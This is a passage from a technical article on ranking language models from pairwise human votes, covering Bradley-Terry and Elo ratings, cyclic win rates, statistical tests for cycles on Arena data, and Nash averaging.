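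A term for position can remove a cycle that position bias caused. But most style features can do little about a cycle, because each language model still has only one score. If each model's answers had a fixed length, for instance, a length term would just divide each score into a part due to length and a remainder. Only a feature of the pairing itself can account for a cycle, since, as Okahara and colleagues point out, features of a single competitor explain nothing that one score per competitor cannot.

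### The same win rates with three different winners

Only the number of votes differs between the rows below. All of them use the running example's win rates, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 55%.

| A–B votes | B–C votes | C–A votes | Total wins of A, B, C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 115, 90, 95 | A, then C (47 points lower), then B (12 lower) |
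| 100 | 100 | 900 | 475, 90, 535 | C, then A (22 points lower), then B (24 lower) |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 52, 63, 95 | B, then C (50 points lower), then A (15 lower) |

The fitting condition makes these results easy to check. With 100 votes per pair, the ratings predict that A beats B in 58.3% of comparisons and C in 56.7%, or 115 wins in total, which matches A's observed count. They also predict that C beats B in 51.7%, which gives B and C their observed totals of 90 and 95. Yet, like the ranking by average win rate, the ratings predict the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

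The ratings understate A's win rate against B, B's against C and C's against A, each by 11.7 percentage points. The fit has to match each model's total wins, so each model's two errors must cancel. With three models and the same number of votes for each pair, this makes all three errors the same size. The fit would produce the same ratings if all three majorities were reversed, with B beating A in 55% of comparisons, C beating B in 65% and A beating C in 70%, because the total wins would still be 115, 90 and 95.

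The order changes with the schedule because the votes imply two incompatible rating gaps for any pair. The direct comparison puts A 35 points below C, while the chain through B puts A 218 points above C. These gaps differ by about 252 points, and the fitted gap falls between them at a point that depends on the number of votes behind each. The direct comparison dominates when C and A have 900 votes between them, and the chain through B has little influence when A and B have only ten.

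Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever one score per model cannot fit the log-odds exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to connect all the models, so only one chain links any two of them and the fit reproduces every observed result. In the running example, leaving out one pair amounts to using the third model as a fixed baseline, so dependence on the baseline is an extreme case of dependence on the schedule.

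The schedule matters even more if it depends on the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ratings may fail to converge when the operator chooses opponents by their current ratings. Their theorem explains why this happens, because each change in the ratings alters the schedule, and the schedule determines which ratings the updates move towards. Swiss-style tournaments and extra sampling of leading models both make the schedule depend on the ratings.

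Bradley-Terry ratings can put models in the wrong order even when the win rates contain no cycles. Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in that order. W beats Y in 60% of comparisons, X beats Z in 60%, W beats Z in 90%, and each model beats the next in 55%. If the operator collects votes only for W–Y, W–Z and X–Z, the fit places Y about 240 points above X, although X beats Y head to head. This happens because Y loses only narrowly to W, which beats Z easily, while X beats Z only narrowly.

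Arena says that since July 2025 it has adjusted for uneven schedules by weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. If applied to each pair, this weighting would count the 900 votes between C and A as 100 and put A back in first place. Arena also says the reweighted scores remain unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it chooses. But when one score per model cannot reproduce the win rates in a table, the scores can only be unbiased relative to a chosen schedule, such as an equal number of votes for every pair.

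Reweighting cannot add votes for pairs that were never compared, and it makes votes on rarely compared pairs very influential. In the last row of the table, each of the ten votes between A and B would count ten times. A won seven of them in the example and would come first, but if it had won only five, B would come first. Arena therefore reports wider confidence intervals for the reweighted scores.

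### Why operators still use one score

When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores rank models in the same order as their average win rates. This follows from the fitting condition, which makes each model's predicted total wins equal its observed total. The same increasing function converts every model's score to its predicted total, so a model with a higher score also has more observed wins. A model's average win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival from the list.

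That quantity is useful. In the running example, A performs best against the field, even though it loses to C. Fang and colleagues say that ranking by wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count, is robust and takes little compute. But the ranking depends on which models are in the field, and adding copies of one model can change the order.

The Bradley-Terry model also has a theoretical justification. Fang and colleagues report that, among all tables with the same average results, the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest entropy, which means that it adds the least structure beyond those averages. An operator who knows only each model's average therefore has a good reason to use it, while one who has the full win-rate matrix can check the predictions against the matrix.

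In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) ran such a check on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They first tested the Bradley-Terry assumption by adding predictors that should be useless if it holds. The predictors improved the fit in every dataset, with a p-value of 0.001 for the Arena votes. This does not show that the votes are cyclic, since a transitive table can also violate the assumption. The misfit may also be very small, since 1.5 million votes can be enough to detect a slight one.

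They then used log loss to compare how well several rating systems predicted the next result. Log loss is lower when a system gives a higher probability to what actually happens, and always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693. Two of the systems can represent cycles, one by giving each competitor several numbers and the other by using each pair's past win rate.

| Dataset | Competitors | Games per competitor | Elo | Several numbers each | Past win rate of pair |
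|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | about 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of data. A more flexible system has more numbers to estimate, and with few games per competitor, the errors in those estimates outweigh the better fit. In tennis, most pairs of players never meet, so past win rates are of little use. The dataset for Hearthstone, a card game, has many games per competitor, and there the flexible systems did better than Elo.

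On Arena, the three systems performed almost equally well, which suggests that strong cycles are uncommon there. In the running example with equal votes, Bradley-Terry ratings have a log loss of 0.685, compared with 0.657 for the true win rates. This 0.028 gap is more than 20 times the largest difference between the three systems on Arena. If Arena's models were as cyclic as A, B and C, the flexible systems should have performed visibly better despite their extra estimation error.

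This is good evidence that one score per model predicts most Arena votes about as well as the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about the order at the top, where only a few points separate the leading models. A small cycle among those models could change which one ranks first without noticeably affecting the average over all 129 models.

### Transitive results that do not fit

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that cycles are not the main reason Elo fails. Many games have a consistent order, but their log-odds do not add up along a chain as the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

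In their three-player example, the first player beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half. If γ is close to one half and δ is close to 1, Elo rates the second player above the first, as in the earlier example where A beats both B and C in 51% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%.

When every pair plays the same number of games, Bradley-Terry ranks players by total wins. If the first player beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ, then over one game per pair the first player's expected wins are 2γ and the second's are 1 − γ + δ. The second player therefore ranks above the first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. When γ is 51%, this happens once δ exceeds 53%, and when γ is 60%, δ must exceed 80%. A player who beats both others in at least two thirds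 of games cannot lose first place in this way, because δ would have to exceed 100%.

The error can be large. With those win rates, a Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 93 points above A and predicts that B beats A in 63% of comparisons, but B actually wins 49%. That prediction would mislead a developer choosing between A and B for one product, because the ranking is based on results across the whole field and the developer only needs to compare two models.

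### Adding a cyclic term

Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo so that it can represent cycles. Their multidimensional Elo uses the Hodge decomposition, which splits the log-odds into a part explained by one score per model and a cyclic remainder. In the simplest version, each model has a score r(i) and two further numbers, x(i) and y(i), and the predicted win rate is

p(i, j) = σ(r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j)).

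Each model's two extra numbers define an arrow from the centre of a circle. The added term favours i if the shorter turn from i's arrow to j's is anticlockwise, and j if it is clockwise. Three arrows of equal length spaced evenly around the circle therefore reproduce rock-paper-scissors. More pairs of numbers can describe more complicated patterns.

In the running example, the scores put A 49 points above C and C 14 points above B. The cyclic term then adds 84 points to A's lead over B, to B's lead over C and to C's lead over A. The resulting leads are 147, 70 and 35 points, which match the observed win rates exactly. (The gaps of 49 and 14 differ from the earlier 47 and 12 because Bradley-Terry fits win rates rather than averaging log-odds. Okahara and colleagues note that with win-or-lose data, even a balanced design does not recover the score part exactly.)

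An exact match on three models is not evidence that the method works, since two score differences and one cyclic term can reproduce any three win rates. Balduzzi and colleagues so tried it on a larger table, which covers seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the rival program Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle: an AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning; an AlphaGo version with a policy network, which proposes moves; and Zen.

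| Result | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs, and multidimensional Elo gets all three right. Across all eight programs, the distance between the predicted and observed tables fell from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with multidimensional Elo. The comparison measures how well each formula describes a known table, so it doesn't show how well the extra numbers would predict new games. Tang and colleagues' Arena results are more relevant to that question, and they show no improvement from the added flexibility.

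Bertrand and colleagues take a different approach, which they call the disc decomposition. They drop the separate score and give each player two numbers, u(i) and v(i), with the prediction

p(i, j) = σ(u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j)).

If all the v values are positive, the expression inside σ equals v(i)v(j) × (u(i)/v(i) − u(j)/v(j)). Bertrand and colleagues interpret u/v as a player's strength and v as its consistency. The stronger player is always favored, and the two players' consistencies scale its advantage. In the example where A beats both rivals in 51% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%, one solution gives A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 0, with consistencies of about 0.02, 2.1 and 1.05. A ranks first, as a Condorcet winner should, and its very low consistency keeps its win rates close to 50%.

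Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a table built from one such pair of numbers per player either has no cycles or has one cycle that runs through all the players. More complicated tables are sums of several such components, at most one of which is transitive. An operator can use this to check roughly whether the largest component is a ranking or a cycle.

They hid 20% of the entries in tables of results from many games and used each method to predict them. On average, the disc decomposition made smaller errors than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers per player. It helped most in strongly cyclic games such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. In tables generated at random, extra numbers per player made the predictions worse because the methods fitted noise.

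Noise can also make a transitive game look cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues examined 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. The main component had a consistent order once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft, a strategy video game, looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 games per pair. With about 100 votes per pair, an apparent cycle in a leaderboard's data may also be noise.

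Later methods are designed to limit this overfitting. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, so the table can still be estimated from sparse votes. It also bounds the estimation error. Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian model whose prior shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the votes support it. The same model can therefore fit both nearly transitive and strongly cyclic data, and it reports how uncertain each part is.

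Better predictions do not by themselves produce a ranking. Multidimensional Elo reproduces every win rate in the running example, but sorting its scores gives A, C, B, the same order as before. Sorting discards the cyclic term that improved the predictions. The disc decomposition gives a ranking only when its main component is transitive, which it is not for A, B and C.

Okahara and colleagues instead report only as much order as the data support. Their blockwise ranking sorts the competitors into ordered groups without ranking those within a group, and a separate graph shows the head-to-head results that are credible enough to state. Both summaries limit the expected share of wrong claims to a level the operator chooses. With enough votes, A, B and C would form a single group, and the graph would show three arrows forming a cycle.

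## Testing a table of win rates for cycles

An operator can test a table of win rates for cycles in four steps: count the circular triples, add up the log-odds around each triple, split the table into a score part and a cyclic part, and compare the cyclic part with what chance alone would produce. The fourth step is needed to show whether the pattern is more than sampling noise, because the first three only describe the observed votes.

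### Counting circular triples

Kendall and Babington Smith's formula gives the number of circular triples, or cycles of three models, in a table. The count helps identify tables to test, but it doesn't show whether a cycle is real. If three models are equally good, each is equally likely to win the majority against another. Two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so the triple will look circular a quarter of the time, however many votes the operator collects. Leading models are close to equal, so many of their triples will look circular by chance. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports a circular triple in 35% of 3,600 tables of language-model verdicts, but interpreting that figure requires an estimate of how many tables would contain one by chance.

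*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) describes another measure, due to Slater, which is the smallest number of pairwise results that must be reversed to make the table transitive. In the running example it is 1, because reversing C's win over A is enough. Slater's measure treats long loops and triples alike, but it is very hard to compute for large tables and, like the count of triples, it ignores margins.

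### Adding the log-odds around a triple

The second step uses the margins by adding the log-odds around the cycle. In the running example, the log-odds are 0.847 for A against B, 0.405 for B against C and 0.201 for C against A, which add up to 1.45. If one score per model fitted the table, the three log-odds would be s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A), and their sum would be zero. Strang and colleagues also prove the converse, that a single set of scores reproduces every win rate if the sum is zero around every loop of a connected table.

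They call such a table arbitrage-free, because nobody could expect to profit by betting around a loop. In such a table, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate comparisons would equal the chance of the three opposite results. In the running example, the two chances are 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 23.1% and 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 5.4%. The first is about 4.3 times the second, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is the same 1.45.

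The variance of a log-odds estimated from n votes is about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. At 100 votes per pair, the three variances are 0.048, 0.042 and 0.040, so the standard error of the sum of the three log-odds is √0.130 = 0.36. The observed sum is about four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that one score per model does not fit the win rates.

A sum far from zero is much weaker evidence of a cycle. If A had beaten C in 55% of comparisons, the table would have no cycle, but the sum would still be 1.05, or 2.9 standard errors from zero. Strang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% and A beats C 51%. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, but the sum is 9.15, six times that of the running example.

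To claim a cycle, the operator has to show that each of the three majorities is real. In the running example, 100 votes per pair are plenty to reject the Bradley-Terry model, but establishing C's 55% majority over A takes about 617 votes.

### Splitting the table into two parts

In a larger table the triples overlap, and a list of their sums is hard to read. The Hodge decomposition summarises them. It finds the scores that minimise

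Σ n(i, j) × (ℓ(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²,

where ℓ(i, j) is the observed log-odds of model i against model j, n(i, j) is their number of comparisons, and the sum runs over all compared pairs. The differences between the fitted scores form the score part of the table, and what is left over is the cyclic part. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, s(i) is just the sum of model i's log-odds against the others, divided by the number of models.

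| | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |
| Sum of squares | 0.923 | 0.218 | 0.704 |

The score part adds up to zero around the loop. The cyclic part favours no model overall, since each gains against one opponent what it loses against the other. The squares of the two parts add up to the total, apart from rounding, so the cyclic share is 0.704/0.923, or 76%.

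With three models and equal numbers of votes, a table must contain a cycle if its cyclic share is above two thirds, and cannot contain one if the share is below one third. In between, either is possible. The table with win rates of 99%, 99% and 51% has no cycle, but its share is 66%, just under the upper limit. The name "cyclic share" is therefore slightly misleading. A cycle appears only where the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the score part and reverse a majority.

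The size of the cyclic part also shows how much less accurate predictions become when each model has a single score. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that when win rates are near 50%, the best possible scores increase log loss by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the running example, the rule gives 0.704/3/8 = 0.029, close to the 0.028 found from the fitted ratings.

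Some software applies the decomposition to differences in win rates instead of log-odds. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes one such version in the Scorio package. This version gives a reasonable ranking but does not test the Bradley-Terry model. If A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 60% and A beat C 78%, Bradley-Terry would fit perfectly, but the differences in win rates would still leave a small cyclic remainder.

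### How much cyclicity noise produces

Almost every table built from a limited number of votes has some cyclic part. Even if one score per model exactly predicts the true win rates, the observed rates differ slightly from them, and these errors almost never cancel around a loop.

A table with n models and E compared pairs has E − n + 1 independent loops. If the win rates are near 50%, sampling noise adds about 4 divided by the number of votes per pair to the squared cyclic part for each loop. Twenty models with 100 votes per pair have 171 independent loops, so noise adds about 6.8 in total even if there are no true cycles. This is almost ten times the 0.704 in the running example. The raw cyclic parts of two tables are therefore not comparable if the tables differ in their numbers of models or votes.

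The parametric bootstrap measures this noise for a particular table:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and calculate the table's cyclic share.
2. For each pair, simulate as many votes as it actually received, using the win rate that the fitted scores predict.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of simulated shares that are at least as large as the observed one.

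For the running example with 100 votes per pair, a normal approximation to the simulated votes gives an average cyclic share of 16%. The share is 76% or higher about 2% of the time.

The share's p-value of 0.02 is much weaker evidence than the four standard errors found from the same votes. This is because the share is a ratio, and the score part of its denominator can shrink by chance when the table is small and the models are close in strength. The likelihood-ratio statistic avoids this problem. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a table that matches every observed win rate and the Bradley-Terry fit. In the running example, which has one independent loop, the statistic is 16.9 and the p-value is about 0.00004. An operator can use the same bootstrap for both statistics and report the share as a measure of how large the cyclic part is.

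### The 2026 lack-of-fit test

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed a family of tests for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. For each pair of competitors, their basic statistic squares the gap between the average margin and the margin predicted by the fitted scores, then multiplies it by the number of times the pair was compared. The statistic is the sum of these values over all pairs. They also derived its distribution if one score per competitor is enough to describe the data, so the user can simulate the threshold for rejecting that assumption.

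In simulations with 30 competitors, ten comparisons per pair and two planted cyclic triples, the count of circular triples detected the misfit in only 8% of runs. A version of the count that used margins detected it in 50%, and the new test in 82%. Counting triples discards the margins and tests each triple separately, whereas the new statistic combines small deviations across the whole table.

The basic test is weaker when some pairs are compared far more often than others, because pairs with few comparisons add noise. In one simulation, Singh and Davidov placed a cyclic triple among the frequently compared pairs. Restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised the detection rate from 11% to 68%. The restriction would not have helped if the cycle had been among the pairs they dropped.

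Leaderboard votes record only a winner. For such data, Singh and Davidov only sketch a version of their test, which uses the gap between each observed win rate and the Bradley-Terry prediction. They report that it did well in preliminary experiments but say it does not fully account for win-or-lose data. For now, the bootstrapped likelihood ratio is the better choice for a leaderboard.

Singh and Davidov also tested nine seasons of the National Basketball Association and, in every season, rejected the hypothesis that one score per team explains the results, with p-values from nearly zero to 0.045. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams, so most of the pattern did not carry over. Because two NBA teams usually meet only two to four times in a season, many of the individual cycles were probably noise, even though the overall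 misfit was not. A cycle in one batch of leaderboard votes needs to be checked against the next batch in the same way.

### Evidence from Arena votes

Xing ran the bootstrap on a public set of 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the battles) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Since 32 models can form 496 pairs, 85% of the table was empty.

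The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulated tables, 95% of which were below 3.5% (p = 0.008). The likelihood ratio test gave a similar result, with a statistic of 70.6 for 43 independent loops (p = 0.007). If the votes were independent, a single set of scores is unlikely to have produced these win rates.

The misfit is small, however. Noise alone would produce more than half of the 4.2%. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that Bradley-Terry scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the running example they lose 0.041 bits, about 30 times as much.

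The result also depends on how ties are counted. It held when Xing required at least 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008) and, more narrowly, at least 50 (p = 0.046). When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with few votes made the excess insignificant. Xing suggests that ties carry little information and dilute the signal. But Arena also counts ties as half a win, so the evidence is weakest under the treatment closest to the published leaderboard.

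No individual triple stood out. The largest sum of log-odds was about three standard errors from zero, which Xing considers unremarkable given how many triples there were. Xing's theory is that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than others, which makes some majorities too narrow and the sums nonzero. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could have the same effect, and that the test covers only the pairs Arena chose to sample.

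Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a source of misfit that can occur without cycles. In 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, voters favored the stronger of two related models more often than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap between related models by a constant. The best-fitting constant was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. Newer votes from 2025 gave similar but less certain figures.

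A positive multiplier changes the size of the gap between two scores but not its direction. Every majority in such a table still agrees with the scores, so there is no cycle, but the log-odds around a triple no longer add up to zero. This may explain part of Xing's result, since the triples with the largest sums included two versions of GPT-4. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes between near-copies also count against the simplest form of Xing's theory. If limited attention were the cause, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be less decisive, but votes between near-copies were more decisive.

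Bakshi and colleagues also fitted models that can represent cycles and tested them on held-out votes. These models improved log loss over plain Bradley-Terry by at most 0.0002 per vote, compared with a possible 0.028 in the running example, and they did worse on pairs absent from the training data. This is the closest thing to a null result on human votes, and it agrees with the earlier comparison of rating systems by Tang and colleagues.

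They also found that the results for each pair varied more than independent votes around the fitted scores should, by a factor of 1.71 in the older data and 1.13 in the newer. This further weakens the case for cycles. Such extra variation can arise when one visitor votes many times or when the mix of visitors changes from week to week. The bootstrap would then underestimate the noise, because it assumes independent votes. Dividing Xing's likelihood ratio of 70.6 by 1.71 would leave 41, slightly less than the 43 that noise produces on average. That correction may be too severe, because the factor comes from a different and larger set of votes and may partly reflect real misfit. An operator who can identify repeat visitors can see how much this matters by resampling whole visitors instead of single votes.

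*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of older Arena models and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others head to head. The stricter forms of transitivity failed, but GPT-4's first place was not in doubt, because a model that beats every other cannot be part of a cycle.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) took every case in Arena's votes where one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept all three in that order. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept the order in 77% of cases and a sequential Elo ranking in 68%. The 23% of cases where Bradley-Terry failed are not all cycles, because a ranking can also contradict a narrow majority when there is no cycle, and many narrow majorities are noise.

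Arena's votes thus show a small but detectable misfit. Neither Xing nor Bakshi and colleagues identified three models that voters reliably put in a cycle. Their data end in mid-2025, so they aren't direct evidence about the models now at the top of the leaderboard.

### Missing pairs and multiple testing

When models are compared only with a fixed baseline, the comparisons form no cycle to test, and Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is then always zero. A perfect fit in that case results from the design and provides no information about the models.

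Checking only triples can also miss longer loops. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, but A is never compared with C, nor B with D. Every group of three is missing a comparison, so a check of complete triples can't detect the loop. Okahara and colleagues call this component of an incomplete table the harmonic part and separate it from the part that circulates around triples. Strang and colleagues see no reason to treat the two differently and measure loops of every length together, which is the safer choice for a leaderboard with many missing comparisons.

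Filling gaps in the table introduces errors. Strang and colleagues show that replacing missing results with random ones exaggerates the cyclic part. Replacing them with Bradley-Terry predictions understates it, because the added entries fit the scores by construction. It's better to leave the gaps and state how many loops the test covered.

When a pair has few votes, one model may have won all of them, which makes its log-odds against the other infinite. Xing adds half a win to each side before calculating the log-odds. This keeps them finite, but the results for such pairs remain very uncertain. The bootstrap should apply the same adjustment to the simulated votes.

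An operator who searches every triple for a cycle will find some by chance. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and about three should have sums more than three standard errors from zero even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of triples, which raises the threshold to 4.1 standard errors. The running example, at 4.0, would narrowly miss it if the operator had picked that triple out of the 1,140. For the 12.9 million triples on the Text Arena, the threshold would be 5.9.

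Testing the whole table at once avoids this correction, but it can miss a cycle confined to a few models. Singh and Davidov show that if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of competitors, their whole-table test eventually cannot detect them. The test could easily miss a cycle among the top five models on a board of 427. Singh and Davidov recommend testing a small group separately, if the user names the group before looking at the results. In simulations with 100 competitors, where half the pairs were compared once and the rest not at all, such a test found cycles among six named competitors 52% of the time.

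The leading models on a leaderboard are an obvious group to name in advance, because the claim that usually matters is which model ranks first. An operator who has no group in mind can search half the votes for cycles and test the candidates on the other half. Okahara and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative to separate tests. Their model gives the probability that the table satisfies each grade of transitivity, so an operator could report, say, a 90% chance that a consistent order exists.

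### Cycles at middling skill

Research on games suggests that cycles might be most common among players of middling strength. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues studied games such as noughts and crosses, chess, Go and StarCraft II. They measured how far strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. Plotted against strength, the amount of cycling forms a shape like a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, widest around the middle and narrow at the top. Middling players can be weak in many different ways, each of which suits a different opponent, while near-perfect players have few weaknesses to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that many textbook games from game theory do not have this shape.

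There does not seem to be any published test of whether language models follow the same pattern. If they did, cycles would be rarest among the best models, which would help anyone who cares mainly about first place. The analogy is doubtful, though, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed result, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play, whereas no single version of a letter of complaint would suit every reader best. Two excellent models may differ in warmth and brevity, and if voters disagree about which matters more, their preferences can remain cyclic however good the models become. The pattern is more likely to hold for factual questions and programming tasks, which are closer to games in this respect.

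An operator could test the idea by dividing a leaderboard into rating bands and running the bootstrap within each. The operator should compare the bands by the size of the cyclic part per loop, after subtracting the noise, rather than by the cyclic share. Models in a narrow band have similar scores, so the score part is small and the cyclic share is high even if the band doesn't contain more cycles.

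## Ranking models by Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, rates models in a cycle without forcing them into an order. It finds a mix of models that no opponent can beat on average, then rates each model by its results against that mix. If one model beats all the others, the mix is that model alone. If the strongest models form a cycle, they tie for first place.

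### A game on the table of log-odds

Balduzzi and colleagues treat the table of log-odds, ℓ(i, j), as a zero-sum game between two players, each of whom picks a model without knowing the other's choice. If the first player picks i and the second picks j, the first receives ℓ(i, j) points and the second loses the same number. Neither player has an advantage, because ℓ(j, i) = −ℓ(i, j).

A player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors soon loses to paper, so the players may also pick at random from several models. Let p(i) be the weight of model i in such a mix, with the weights adding up to 1. The mix is unbeatable if, for every model j,

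Σᵢ p(i) × ℓ(i, j) ≥ 0.

An unbeatable mix of models has average log-odds of at least zero against any single model, and therefore against any other mix. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every table of log-odds has at least one unbeatable mix, and standard linear programming software can find one quickly. Game theorists call a pair of such mixes a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

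Some tables have several unbeatable mixes. If two models have identical results, for example, the operator can move weight from one to the other without making the mix easier to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even of them, the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(i) ln p(i). They prove that this mix is unique, so two operators with the same table will always get the same ratings.

The rating of model i, which they call its Nash average, is its average log-odds against the chosen mix:

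n(i) = Σⱼ p(j) × ℓ(i, j).

No rating can be above zero, because a model with a positive rating would beat the mix. The mix draws with itself, so the weighted average of its members' ratings is zero. Since none of those ratings can be positive, every model with weight in the mix has a rating of exactly zero. Multiplying the ratings by 174 converts them to points on the Elo scale.

### Why C gets the most weight in the running example

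In the running example, the log-odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and 0.201 for C over A. An opponent who picks A gains 0.847 when the mix plays B and loses 0.201 when it plays C. To stop A from winning on average, the mix needs at least 4.2 times as much C as B. To stop B, it needs at least 0.48 times as much A as C, and to stop C, at least 0.49 times as much B as A. The only mix that meets all three conditions has weights of about 0.28 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.58 for C.

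In any cycle of three models, each model's weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. C gets the most weight because A beats B by the widest margin and C is the only model that beats A. C gets this weight even though it beats A in only 55% of comparisons and loses to B in 60%.

A model's weight is therefore not a measure of its quality, and a leaderboard sorted by weight can penalise a model for improving. Suppose A improves and beats B in 90% of comparisons instead of 70%, with the other results unchanged. A's weight falls from 0.28 to 0.14, and C's rises from 0.58 to 0.78, because more C is needed in the mix to offset A's larger advantage over B.

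The operator should publish the ratings, which are all zero for the three models in the running example. Only models outside the mix get a rating other than zero. Suppose a fourth model, D, loses to A in 80% of comparisons, to B in 70% and to C in 60%. D loses to the mix, so it gets no weight. Its rating is −(0.28 × 1.386 + 0.14 × 0.847 + 0.58 × 0.405), or about −0.74, which is 129 Elo points below the other three.

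### Copies of a model

Leaderboards often list several versions of one model, and these can distort a simple average. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three models in a symmetrical cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6 (a win rate of 99%). Each model's average log-odds is zero. They then add a second copy of C:

| | Average, one C | Average, two Cs | Weight, one C | Weight, two Cs | Nash average |
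|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 each | 0 |

B now ranks first by simple average, 400 Elo points ahead of A, although no model has changed. This is because B beats both copies of C, while A loses to both. In the unbeatable mix, the two copies share C's old weight, and every rating stays at zero.

The same happens in the running example. If the leaderboard listed three copies of C, B's average win rate would rise from 45% to 52.5% and A's would fall from 57.5% to 51.25%, moving B from last place to first. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the Bradley-Terry ranking would change in the same way. The Nash averages would all remain zero.

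Copies of a model can also distort Bradley-Terry ratings when the models have a consistent order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of matches, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C in only about 63% of matches, because the many close results against B outweigh the single lopsided result between A and C.

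Adding a weak model also leaves the other ratings unchanged under Nash averaging. If the new model loses on average to the existing mix, that mix is still unbeatable, so the new model gets no weight. An operator can therefore list as many old or poor models as they like. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because nobody has to decide which entries are redundant.

In practice, versions of a model are seldom exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates are often easy to find and merge, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that if each added version does no better than the original against any opponent, the weights of all unrelated models stay the same. Many near-duplicates meet this condition, and an older checkpoint of a model usually would.

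### Purely transitive and purely cyclic tables

The main theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues describes two extreme cases. In the first, the table is purely transitive, which for them means that one score per model reproduces every log-odds exactly. Nash averaging then puts all the weight on the model with the highest score, or splits it equally among models tied for the top. Each model's Nash average is its score minus the top score, so the order and the gaps are the same as with Bradley-Terry ratings. An operator whose table fits the Bradley-Terry model would therefore gain only protection against copies of models added later by switching to Nash averaging.

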